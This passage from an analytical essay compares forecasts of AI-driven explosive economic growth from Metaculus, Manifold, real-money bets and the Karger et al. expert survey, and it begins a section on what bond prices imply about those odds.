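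The most direct question about growth is Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%…* (2020). Forecasters give the first year in which world output will be more than 30 percent above its level in any earlier year. Growth counts whether or not AGI causes it, but recovery from a slump does not. The conditional question, on 30 percent growth within fifteen years of human-level AI, has its own criteria for such AI. The 2022 essay describes them as fairly strict and roughly comparable to those for the first general AI system. The lag question, on the years between AGI and the first 25 percent jump in world output, assumes that both happen.

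In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024), forecasters give a growth rate instead of a date. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?*, chose a target that requires average growth of about 19 percent a year for four years. Two simpler questions are Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be…*, about the fastest year of this century, and Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?*

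The table shows the latest forecast for each question, with earlier forecasts where useful. Ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Metaculus question | Median or probability | Range | Forecasters | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First general AI system | July 2032 | Nov 2027 – Dec 2041 | 1,741 | August 2025 |
| | October 2032 | | about 1,900 | July 2026 |
| 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI | 58% | | 174 | October 2025 |
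| First year 30% above any earlier year | January 2055 | Dec 2035 – 2123 | 114 | November 2025 |
| | October 2059 | Aug 2038 – 2134 | 114 | February 2026 |
| Years from AGI to a 25% jump | 3.36 | −1.59 to 13.7 | 65 | November 2025 |
| | 3.35 | | 69 | July 2026 |
| Average growth five years after AGI | 9.45% | 3.9% – 23.3% | 32 | June 2025 |
| World output doubles in four years before 2050 | 43% | | 92 | October 2025 |
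| Highest growth in any year this century | 11.3% | 7.2% – 28.9% | 52 | August 2026 |
| Growth in 2030 | 4.39% | 2.9% – 6.0% | 36 | June 2026 |

### Multiplying the answers

In late 2025, when the conditional question stood at 58 percent, the median date for the first general AI system was about mid-2033. That means a 50 percent chance by then. If explosive growth follows within fifteen years 58 percent of the time, the chance of it by mid-2048 is at least

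0.50 × 0.58 = 29 percent

With Metaculus's newer median of October 2032, the same 29 percent applies to October 2047. The 29 percent is a lower limit because it leaves out explosive growth without AGI and every case in which AGI arrives after the median date and explosive growth follows quickly.

The direct question passes this test. A straight line between its 25th percentile and its median gives about 41 percent by mid-2048 in the November 2025 copy and about 37 percent in the February 2026 copy, which Longterm Wiki stores.

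The test is easy to pass, though, and the 29 percent is less reliable than it looks. If the human-level AI in the conditional question is harder to build than the first general AI system, the chance that it exists by mid-2033 is below 50 percent. The multiplication also assumes that an early AGI is as likely to lead to explosive growth as a late one. If the chance of explosive growth were only 40 percent for an AGI that arrives before mid-2033, the product would be 20 percent.

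The 2022 essay multiplied the same pair of forecasts, but the result was less consistent with the direct forecast of explosive growth. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 75 percent chance of the stronger form of AGI by 2090 and a 67 percent chance that explosive growth would follow within fifteen years. Multiplying these gives about a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2105. Since that is a lower limit, the median of the direct forecast should have been 2105 or earlier, but it was 2127.

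Over the next four years, the AGI median moved from 2055 to 2032 and the direct growth median from 2127 to the 2050s, while the conditional probability fell from 67 to 58 percent. Perhaps, as forecasters saw systems getting closer to passing a list of tests, they came to doubt that passing them would be enough for a machine to transform the economy.

### Why the lag question seems to disagree

Adding the median lag of 3.35 years to the median AGI date of October 2032 gives early 2036, about two decades before the direct question's median. The two results are compatible because the lag question assumes that explosive growth happens, while the direct question also covers futures in which it never does.

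One can put the missing condition back. If growth follows AGI 58 percent of the time, the overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the chance that AGI has arrived, and has had time to affect growth, reaches

0.50 / 0.58 = 86 percent

In the August 2025 forecast, the chance of AGI reaches 75 percent at the end of 2041. A lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times with a long tail, reaches 86 percent in about 2053 when fitted to that point and the median. Adding three or four years for the lag gives 2056 or 2057, between the two direct medians of January 2055 and October 2059. The method is too rough to expect such close agreement, since a different curve could move the answer by a decade, but the result does show that the twenty-year gap needs no special explanation.

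The later part of the direct forecast is also consistent with the other forecasts. It gives a 75 percent chance of explosive growth by 2123, while the conditional forecast gives only a 58 percent chance within fifteen years of AGI. But the forecast on the lag question implies that about a quarter of the booms that follow AGI take roughly fifteen years or longer to start. If the 58 percent covers only the other three quarters, the chance that a boom eventually follows AGI is 0.58 / 0.75, or about 77 percent.

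### Which other answers fit

The doubling question and the direct one give the same probability. Interpolating between the percentiles of the November 2025 forecast gives a 43 percent chance of a year with 30 percent growth by 2050, equal to the forecast chance of a four-year doubling. The two events can occur separately, since four years of 20 percent growth would double output without a 30 percent year, and a single 30 percent year would lead to a doubling only with about 15 percent growth in each of the other three. Still, most economies that met one condition would probably meet the other. The doubling forecast was 34 percent in a Metaculus copy from December 2024, which had one fewer forecaster, and individual answers then mostly lay between 5 and 50 percent.

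The forecast for growth five years after AGI is harder to reconcile with the rest. The upper quartile is 23.3 percent, and forecasters put only a 2.5 percent chance on growth above 100 percent, so the chance of growth above 30 percent is probably about 20 percent, far below 58 percent. If the forecast is for average growth over the first five years, the gap is reasonable, because a boom could start late in that period. Three years at 5 percent followed by two at 30 percent, for example, average about 14 percent. If the forecast is for the annual rate reached by the fifth year, the two forecasts conflict, because the lag forecast implies that over half of all booms would have begun by then and many would still be under way.

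The forecast for the highest annual growth this century contradicts the forecast on the direct question. Its upper quartile is 28.9 percent, so forecasters give slightly less than a 25 percent chance of a year of 30 percent growth by 2100. The direct question implies about 65 percent. Differences in the rules can't explain the gap, because the direct question excludes recoveries from a slump, which should if anything make its probability lower.

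A better explanation is that few people keep the forecast for the highest growth up to date. The median for that question was 12 percent in the 2022 essay and is still 11.3 percent, although the direct median has moved about seventy years closer since then. The upper quartile was 76 percent growth in a Metaculus copy from February 2025, when the question had 46 forecasters, and is 28.9 percent now that it has 52. A handful of people can therefore move the odds of explosive growth from well above a quarter to just below it. The direct forecast seems more credible, because it has twice as many forecasters and is consistent with the forecasts on three other questions.

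### Is "transformative AI" on Metaculus a forecast of growth?

Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) is another possible source for an AI timeline, with a median of May 2040 in February 2026. However, its forecast may already incorporate economic growth, because Cotra included growth in her definition of transformative AI. The lag question, written by the Metaculus user nostramus, quotes that definition in its background text.

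Forecasters clearly don't think AI must already have caused explosive growth to count as transformative. In November 2025 they expected transformative AI in May 2042, almost thirteen years before the first year of explosive growth, and by February 2026 the gap was more than nineteen years. But they may still take the term to mean software capable of causing such growth. If so, multiplying by 58 percent would count some doubts twice, as it would with Cotra's own dates. The date for the first general AI system is a safer input, because the tests for it don't involve growth.

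### Manifold's play-money markets

Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2035?* has the same threshold as the direct Metaculus question and resolves based on figures from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or a similarly credible source. In May 2025, its 44 traders put the chance at 25 percent. In early July, Manifold's markets stood at 3 percent for 2027 (19 traders) and 45 percent for 2043 (30 traders). A trader's comment gives 36 percent for 2040.

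Manifold's estimate for 2035 matches that of Metaculus, where the 25th percentile was December 2035. For 2043, Manifold's 45 percent is about ten points higher than Metaculus's estimate. The match is weaker evidence than if the two sites were fully separate, because Matthew Barnett wrote both the 2040 Manifold market and several of the Metaculus questions, and probably drew some of the same people to both sites.

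Other prices on Manifold contradict each other. Traders put the chance that world growth will exceed 21 percent by the end of the century at 28 percent. Any year of 30 percent growth before 2043 would satisfy that condition, so the chance should be at least 45 percent. In Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%…*, traders gave a 35 percent chance that, by 2100, world output would grow about a hundredfold in one year. Taken literally, the two prices mean a hundredfold jump is more likely than growth above 21 percent. The chance of a hundredfold jump before 2027 was 3 percent, the same as the chance of 30 percent growth.

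Traders could in principle profit from such mistakes. Someone could buy "yes" on 21 percent growth this century for 28 and "no" on 30 percent growth before 2043 for 55. If growth reached 30 percent before 2043, the "yes" share would pay 100. Otherwise, the "no" share would. The trader would spend 83 and get back at least 100. But the money could be tied up until 2043, so the guaranteed return is only about 1 percent a year, and the currency is worth nothing outside the site. Betting against an event priced at 3 percent also offers little, since it can earn at most about 3 percent in total.

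Manifold's copy of the Metaculus AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, has an expected date in 2036, while the Metaculus median is 2032. Much of that gap could come from comparing a mean with a median. The Manifold version had only 23 traders in April 2026. Another Manifold question, *Will AGI cause US nominal GDP to at least double between 2025 to 2035?*, had 14 traders by February and stood at 69 percent. Doubling in ten years takes growth of 7.2 percent a year, and part of that can be inflation because the question uses nominal GDP, so the 69 percent isn't a forecast of explosive growth.

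### What real-money bets add

Barnett has also bet money on explosive growth by 2043. He bet against Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the ten-step argument that the probability of AGI by 2043 is below 1 percent, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who set out the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Both gave odds of four to one, as Moll did in the 2026 bet on American growth.

The break-even probability is again 20 percent, which implies that Barnett thought the chance was higher and his opponents thought it was lower. Their estimates could have been 45 percent and 1 percent, for example. Caplan's reason for doubting it is that permits, politics and shortages would slow everything down. He wonders how world output could more than double in a year when builders wait a decade for permits, but he would lose the bet if output grew by only 30 percent.

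The terms also show how hard it is to design a reward for correctly predicting whether growth will be explosive. Caplan and Barnett set their stakes in shares of the S&P 500 index, because $2,000 would be trivial in the rich world that Barnett predicts. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* ties the stakes to consumer prices, which protects their purchasing power but doesn't make them grow with the economy. Caplan and Barnett's bet is cancelled if either man dies before 2043. Metaculus forecasters face a similar problem, though without money involved, since few of today's forecasters will be alive in 2100, when the site plans to settle the conditional question.

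### Small groups and distant scores

The growth questions each have between 32 and 174 forecasters, while the question about the AGI date has about 1,900. Multiplying the forecasts therefore combines a large group's views on AGI with a much smaller group's views on growth. People who choose to answer a question about explosive growth may also find the idea unusually plausible or object to it unusually strongly.

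There is good evidence that forecasters don't reconcile their answers across questions. The July 2026 list on Metaculus has a median of August 2028 for a weaker form of general AI, and a median of 28 months from there to superintelligence. Together, these put superintelligence at the end of 2030, almost two years before the median for the first general AI system, which would be far less capable. Medians don't add up exactly, but superintelligence should not come first. The 2022 essay found the same contradiction in the forecasts of its time.

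Forecasters are rewarded for accuracy mainly on near-term questions. In a project with the website Our World in Data, Metaculus asked for forecasts 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead, including forecasts of growth in world GDP per person. It offered $8,000 for accuracy on the one-year questions and another $8,000 for the three-year ones. For the longer horizons it paid $4,000 for good comments instead, because the outcomes would not be known for at least a decade. The public questions averaged 19 forecasters each.

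Possible catastrophes distort the incentive further, because forecasters can't be scored if everyone is dead. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance to explosive growth, 40 percent to ordinary growth, and 20 percent to a disaster that kills everyone before either. Her honest answer for explosive growth is 40 percent. But Metaculus can score her only in the 80 percent of futures without the disaster, so she maximises her expected score by answering 0.40 / 0.80, or 50 percent.

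The bias can also go the other way. If she gives explosive growth a 40 percent chance but thinks half of those futures would end in disaster before the site could score her, her best answer falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60), or 25 percent. Nobody knows how many forecasters think like this. Many probably enter what they believe, but those who worry most about AI have the most reason not to.

### The case for asking anyway

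Metaculus concedes that accuracy falls as the horizon gets longer. It argues that people need to think about the long term whether or not the data are good, and that conventional forecasts often ignore existential risk and the possibility of a technological singularity. A budget office that assumes 1.7 percent growth for thirty years is also making a long-range forecast, and in effect it gives explosive growth a probability of zero without having to defend that number.

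Precise rules and public records have some value even before the outcome is known, because they let readers catch the contradictions described above and see that the direct median moved from 2127 to the 2050s. In the Our World in Data project, Metaculus also hired forecasters from the top 2 percent of the site and had them explain their reasoning. Their track records come from questions that have already closed, most of which covered much shorter periods, so it isn't clear how much of their skill carries over to questions about 2050.

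The best recent evidence on AI forecasts covers about one year. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. The respondents had unusually short timelines and interests similar to those of Metaculus forecasters, though they were not a Metaculus sample. Their median forecast for the best score on a test of very difficult mathematics was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On a set of machine-learning research problems, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecast was too high on one programming test, at 88 percent against 81, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

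Respondents did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only about $19 billion. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 did about as well overall as those who expected it later, so the results don't show whose timeline is better.

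That record supports the AGI dates more than the growth forecasts, because growth depends on how people use AI as well as on what it can do. The revenue error suggests that even enthusiasts can underestimate economic effects. But $30 billion is only about 0.03 percent of world output, and revenue can double many times before it measurably affects global growth.

The forecast for world growth in 2030 will be the first of these that can be checked. Matthew Barnett wrote the question in 2020, and the median forecast rose from 3.79 percent in November 2025 to 4.39 percent in June 2026, with a 25 percent chance of growth above 6 percent. Growth near 3 percent would be little evidence against the median forecast of explosive growth in the 2050s. Growth above 6 percent would be faster than in almost any year since 1960 and would give forecasters good reason to move that median earlier.

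## What do economists and forecasters expect when asked directly?

Karger and colleagues drew up lists of economists and AI specialists, invited them, and paid them to complete a survey that took eight hours on average. Forecasters on Metaculus, by contrast, choose which questions to answer. The median economist in the survey expects the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median forecast rises only to 3.5 percent.

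The survey is the strongest evidence that informed people expect growth to stay far below explosive rates. Its strength depends on how the researchers turned the answers into probabilities and on what kind of AI the respondents had in mind.

### Who answered

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. About 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts completed it. After removing those who didn't meet the entry criteria, Karger and colleagues had 69 economists, 27 people from companies that develop or apply advanced AI, and 25 policy researchers from think tanks and similar institutions. They usually combine the last two groups as "AI experts". They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

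The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The researchers therefore gave more weight to economists whose experience level or continent was under-represented. This lowered the economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent, so senior North American economists seem to expect less growth from AI than other economists do. The researchers did not weight the other groups' answers.

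### Three descriptions of 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive wherever people can, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
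- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counts only if AI is as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that professional's 2025 salary. For each description, respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts, looking back from the end of 2030, would most often choose it as the best match. They then forecast average American GDP growth over five-year periods.

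| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Median growth, 2045–49 | Median growth if rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

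The economists' forecasts are consistent with one another. Their medians are 2.0 percent growth after slow progress, 2.8 percent after moderate progress and 3.5 percent after rapid progress. Weighting these by the probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 = 2.6 percent

which is almost the same as their unconditional forecast.

These forecasts are optimistic by ordinary standards. Karger and colleagues compare them with two outside forecasts of growth in the late 2040s, 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 on the economists' rapid path than on their unconditional path. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3 percent would exceed the average of about 4 percent during the American post-war boom, from 1951 to 1973, but it is less than a fifth of the threshold for explosive growth.

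### The odds of growth above 10 percent

To get the ranges in the table, the researchers took the weighted median of the economists' answers at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For example, the weighted median of the economists' 90th percentiles is 7.0 percent. The researchers cite research suggesting that this method produces more accurate forecasts than averaging people's probabilities.

The median also hides the most extreme views, because it stays the same whether the highest answer is 10 percent or 100 percent. In the rapid scenario, the median of the AI experts' 90th percentile forecasts is 9.3 percent, but a quarter of those forecasts are 15.9 percent or higher.

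To show such disagreement, the researchers also built a mixture distribution. They fitted a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and then averaged the curves. Drawing a number from the mixture is like picking a respondent at random and then drawing a growth rate from that person's curve. It gives these odds of growth averaging more than 10 percent a year in 2045–49:

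| Group | All things considered | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 0.8% | 7.4% |

A minority of the economists account for most of their 5 percent probability. A bell curve fitted to the medians of the percentiles they gave (1.0, 3.5 and 7.0) puts the probability of growth above 10 percent at well under 1 percent.

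The unconditional odds of growth above 10 percent are probably too low. Superforecasters give rapid AI progress a 12.6 percent chance, and they give growth above 10 percent a 5.6 percent chance if that progress happens. Together, these imply a 0.7 percent chance from the rapid scenario alone, but their odds across all scenarios are only 0.4 percent. The odds from AI experts and the public are inconsistent in the same way, and only the economists' odds are consistent.

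The likely cause is the use of a normal curve fitted to three percentiles. A forecaster who sees a 3 percent chance of a huge boom can't express it in a 90th percentile, and the fitted curve's tails are too thin to include it.

The chart of the mixture also groups all growth above 10 percent together, so growth of 11 percent and growth of 40 percent look the same. The researchers applied this cap so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate the measured spread. The cap is sensible for studying typical opinion, but it removes the part of the distribution that matters most for explosive growth.

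The researchers also checked the answers for mistakes and flagged any growth forecast above 30 percent as a possible typing error. An economist who expected explosive growth would have received an email asking her to review her answer, though she could keep it. The checks changed the results only slightly. After people revised their answers and the researchers removed the remaining contradictions, the superforecasters' median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent, while the economists' stayed at 3.5 percent.

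The odds of a 30 percent year can't be inferred from these figures. They could be lower, because growth above 10 percent need not reach 30, or higher, because a five-year average can hide a single explosive year. Asking directly about growth above a threshold in a single year would avoid both problems. The Forecasting Research Institute used this format in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and experts for the odds of world output growing by more than 15 percent in a year.

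### Why they expect so little growth

Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to the slow and uneven spread of new technology. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others expected trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset some of the gains. Many also mentioned the time needed to build power stations, chip factories and data centres, and one wrote that power plants and robots "need to be built first".

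The economists also expect AI to spread slowly. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. Workers would still receive 45 percent of national income in 2050, down from about 55 percent in 2025. So these economists expect the economy to still run largely on human labour two decades after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. Models that produce explosive growth assume that firms put AI to work much faster.

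Slow adoption is a good reason to expect ordinary growth in 2030, but a weaker reason to expect it in the late 2040s. If AI can do most work by 2030, firms will have had at least fourteen years to adopt it by 2045. Adoption could take longer, as it did with electricity, but that would postpone a boom rather than prevent it. The survey has no question about the 2050s or 2060s, so its results can't distinguish respondents who expect a boom then from those who expect none at all.

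The other reasons explain less of the gap. Ageing and lower immigration might take about a percentage point off growth, which is a large change to a forecast of 3.5 percent but a very small one to a forecast of 30 percent. Shortages of chips and electricity could matter much more. But some of the models in the fourth section include the cost of expanding computing power quickly and still produce growth above 10 percent, so explaining the gap by shortages requires an estimate of how severe they would be.

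Some respondents thought rapid progress could lower growth through war, social unrest or a loss of control over AI. Others expected many people to stop working. The economists' median forecast is that 55 percent of adults will be working or looking for work in 2050 after rapid progress, down from 62.6 percent in 2025. With fewer people working, output per hour has to grow faster than GDP, and the economists' median forecast for its growth is 4.0 percent a year.

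Karger and colleagues also looked at the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030. This group expected AI to cause scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh every obstacle. A few doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure, because they were unsure whether statisticians would count production in space or whether the United States would still exist.

The page where respondents entered their forecasts prominently displayed historical growth rates, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have anchored on them too heavily. Superforecasters relied on historical trends more than on any other consideration. A follow-up survey that hid these rates from half the respondents would show how much they influenced the forecasts.

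### Is "rapid by 2030" the same as AGI?

Someone who expects explosive growth could accept all these forecasts but object that they assume less capable AI than explosive growth requires. The rapid scenario describes machines that surpass people at "most" tasks, while explosive growth in economic models usually requires machines that can do nearly all of them. A world that fell somewhat short of the rapid scenario would also count as rapid if it was closer to that scenario than to the moderate one. When respondents imagined something other than the scenario as written, it was most often fast progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

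In other ways the scenario is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute panel's definition of AGI, because it includes capable robots and rules out AI that costs more than a human professional. Someone who took the description literally would have good reason to expect it to affect growth more than the panel's AGI would.

A weaker reading of "most tasks" can't explain the low forecasts by itself. Suppose it means 80 percent, and displaced workers all move to the remaining 20 percent. Under the formula for the ten-task economy, output can rise 25-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Over twenty years, that is 17 percent growth a year. With an elasticity of 0.25, it is about 11 percent. A respondent who forecasts 3.5 percent must also expect firms to leave most of the automatable work to people, or displaced workers to have great trouble finding other jobs.

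The unconditional forecasts avoid the problem of definition because they cover every kind of AI that might exist by the late 2040s. The scenarios specify the state of AI only in 2030, so a careful forecaster would allow for AGI arriving later, for example in 2038, even if progress up to 2030 is slow.

The panel's answers show that its members expect little growth from AGI. In a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, the median expert gave growth a 10 percent chance of exceeding 6.0 percent in 2045–49. The experts' timelines from that spring imply roughly a 30 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2045. Even if that whole 10 percent came from futures with AGI, growth would exceed 6 percent in no more than about a third of them.

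Davidson, by contrast, gave a 60 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would lead to growth above 30 percent. The comparison is rough, because it combines medians from two surveys and an AGI that arrived in 2044 would have little time to affect the economy, but these problems don't fully explain the gap. The typical expert on the panel either expects AGI to take many years to speed up growth or doubts that it would speed up growth much at all.

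### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compiled published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points (Daron Acemoglu) to about 30 (Epoch AI's *GATE* model). Cunningham thinks forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about how quickly people will adopt it or how well it can substitute for human work.

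The estimates he collected partly support him. Acemoglu assumes that AI will profitably take over 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and reduce labour costs on those tasks by 27 percent. After he allows for costs other than labour, productivity rises by about 0.7 percent over the decade. Korinek and Suh assume that AI can do all work within twenty years, and they get growth of about 18 percent a year. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from assumptions about what AI can do.

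But changing only that assumption doesn't close the gap. If AI took over half of all tasks and the rest of Acemoglu's calculation stayed the same, productivity would rise by about 8 percent in ten years, or less than 1 percent a year. In *GATE*, growth passes 30 percent a year at around that level of automation. The remaining difference comes from how much each automated task saves, how fast automation happens and whether people invest the gains in more machines. Part of the dispute is over labels, because the savings per task could be called an assumption about AI or about economics.

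Some of the largest numbers aren't forecasts either. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, lead author of the *GATE* paper, as saying he doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim by measuring where the differences in their respondents' forecasts came from. They used variance, which is the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean. If people mainly disagree about AI, they should assign very different probabilities to rapid progress but expect similar growth if it happens. If they mainly disagree about economics, their growth forecasts should differ even within the same scenario. The total variance includes each person's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between people.

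| Source of variance in growth, 2045–49 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 75.3% | 65.1% | 78.3% | 66.4% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 19.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 29.2% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

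In every group, disagreement about growth within a scenario is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about which scenario will happen. The economists' figures for 2025–29 are similar, at 16.1 and 0.3 percent of the variance. The researchers conclude that experts disagree mostly about the economic effects of AI, contrary to Cunningham's view. Most of the variance, however, comes from each person's own uncertainty.

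### Why the share for AI progress is so small

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid AI progress a 40 percent chance and the other 10 percent. Both expect rapid progress to raise growth, from 2 to 8 percent in one case and from 2.4 to 6 percent in the other. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about its effects for only 3 percent. So the method can detect disagreement about AI progress when it matters for growth.

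The share for AI disagreement depends on two things: how much people's probabilities of rapid progress vary, and how much faster the group as a whole expects the economy to grow if it happens. More exactly,

variance from disagreement about AI = (variance of the probabilities) × (gap in growth)²

The imaginary pair's probabilities are 0.15 above and below their average, and the gap is 5.36 percentage points. This gives 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65, or 11 percent of the total variance of 6.05.

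For the real economists, the published shares imply a gap of only about 1.4 points in the late 2040s. If one economist thinks rapid progress is 10 percentage points more likely than another does, her growth forecast should be about 0.14 points higher. Even strong disagreement about AI would therefore hardly show in their growth forecasts.

If the economists expected a gap of 27 percentage points, such as the gap between 3 and 30 percent growth, the same spread of probabilities would produce about as much variance as all four sources now produce together. The result therefore depends on the respondents' shared belief that rapid AI progress would have a modest effect. It is good evidence about this sample but weaker evidence about the wider debate, which includes people who expect AI to multiply growth tenfold. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme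 views in the AI industry.

The way the researchers prepared the data may also have narrowed the gap. Respondents gave a full range of growth rates only for the rapid scenario and for their unconditional forecast. The researchers had to work out the range for slow and moderate progress combined, and they could not do this for some respondents.

Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and expects growth of about 8 percent if it happens. Her unconditional forecast should then include a substantial chance of growth above 6 percent. If that forecast instead centres on 3 percent, with only a 2 percent chance of growth above 6 percent, her answers are inconsistent whatever she forecasts for the other scenarios. Solving for the variance of growth in those scenarios would give a negative number, but a variance can't be negative.

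Karger and colleagues dropped such answers from the decomposition. In their text, they report losing 11 to 21 percent of economists' distributions, depending on the question and year, but their detailed table gives 7 percent for growth in 2030 and 16 percent for 2050. They lost around 40 percent of the public's distributions. People who expect rapid AI to change growth a lot are more likely to fail the test, so dropping their answers probably makes the scenarios look more alike than respondents thought they were.

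Combining slow and moderate progress also makes disagreement about which of the two will happen look like disagreement about economics. The effect is probably small, because the economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.8 points. Separating the scenarios could move perhaps one or two percent of the total variance from economics to AI.

A more serious problem is that the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two people could agree on the rapid scenario and still disagree about whether AI will improve enormously or hardly at all between 2030 and 2045. The method would count that as disagreement about economics. Even for 2030, one person might imagine AI that barely meets the description while another imagines AI far beyond it.

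Karger and colleagues recognise that differing interpretations of the scenarios would weaken their case against Cunningham, but they think the effect is limited because the written explanations suggest that most people understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways. This argument is more convincing for the 2030 forecasts than for the 2050 forecasts.

Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic's comparison of its staff with American adults supports Cunningham, at least on unemployment, while the Asterisk debate between Besiroglu and Clancy supports Karger and colleagues. Both could be right about different people, since the gap between AI companies and the public may come mostly from disagreement about AI, and the gap among economists who study growth mostly from disagreement about economics.

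### What happened when opinions about AI shifted

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides a rough test. Its members answered the shorter survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026, near the end of the main survey, and were much more optimistic about AI progress. Their growth forecasts were only slightly different:

| Group | Median chance of rapid progress, main survey → panel | Median growth in 2045–49 | Median growth if rapid |
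|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% → 20% | 2.5% → 3.0% | 3.5% → 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% → 23% | 3.0% → 3.0% | 5.3% → 6.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% → 15% | 2.5% → 2.5% | 4.0% → 3.4% |

The panel's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely, but their growth forecast was only half a percentage point higher. Forecast growth differs by about 1.4 points between the scenarios, so the extra 10 percentage points of probability would explain less than a third of that increase. Among AI experts and superforecasters, the unconditional median didn't change.

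The two surveys questioned different people, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how opinions changed over time. Karger and colleagues think the panel's higher odds of rapid progress could reflect either its membership or the later date. Either way, shorter AI timelines alone would do little to raise these groups' growth forecasts. Their odds of explosive growth would rise substantially only if they also expected much faster growth from a given level of AI.

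## What do asset prices say about the odds?

Bond prices are another source of evidence about what people expect. Someone who buys a thirty-year bond can lose a lot of money if their forecast is wrong, whereas someone who answers a survey about 2050 loses nothing. We can work backwards from today's prices to the odds of explosive growth that would make them reasonable.

### Growth and interest rates

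The most useful price for judging these odds is the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. The American government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield, the annual return to someone who holds them until they mature, therefore measures the real rate fairly directly.

People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Lenders then become scarce, and interest rates rise. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

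r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to having little now and a lot later. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the rule in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to test whether investors expect transformative AI.

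Nobody is certain of explosive growth, though, and it is harder to work out how a small chance of it would affect real interest rates. Suppose growth is 2 percent and each year there is a 1 percent chance that it jumps to 30 percent and stays there. The chance of a jump within thirty years is 26 percent. On average, about four of the thirty years would be boom years, which raises expected growth to nearly 6 percent a year. Putting that average into the Ramsey rule would give a real rate of about 7 percent.

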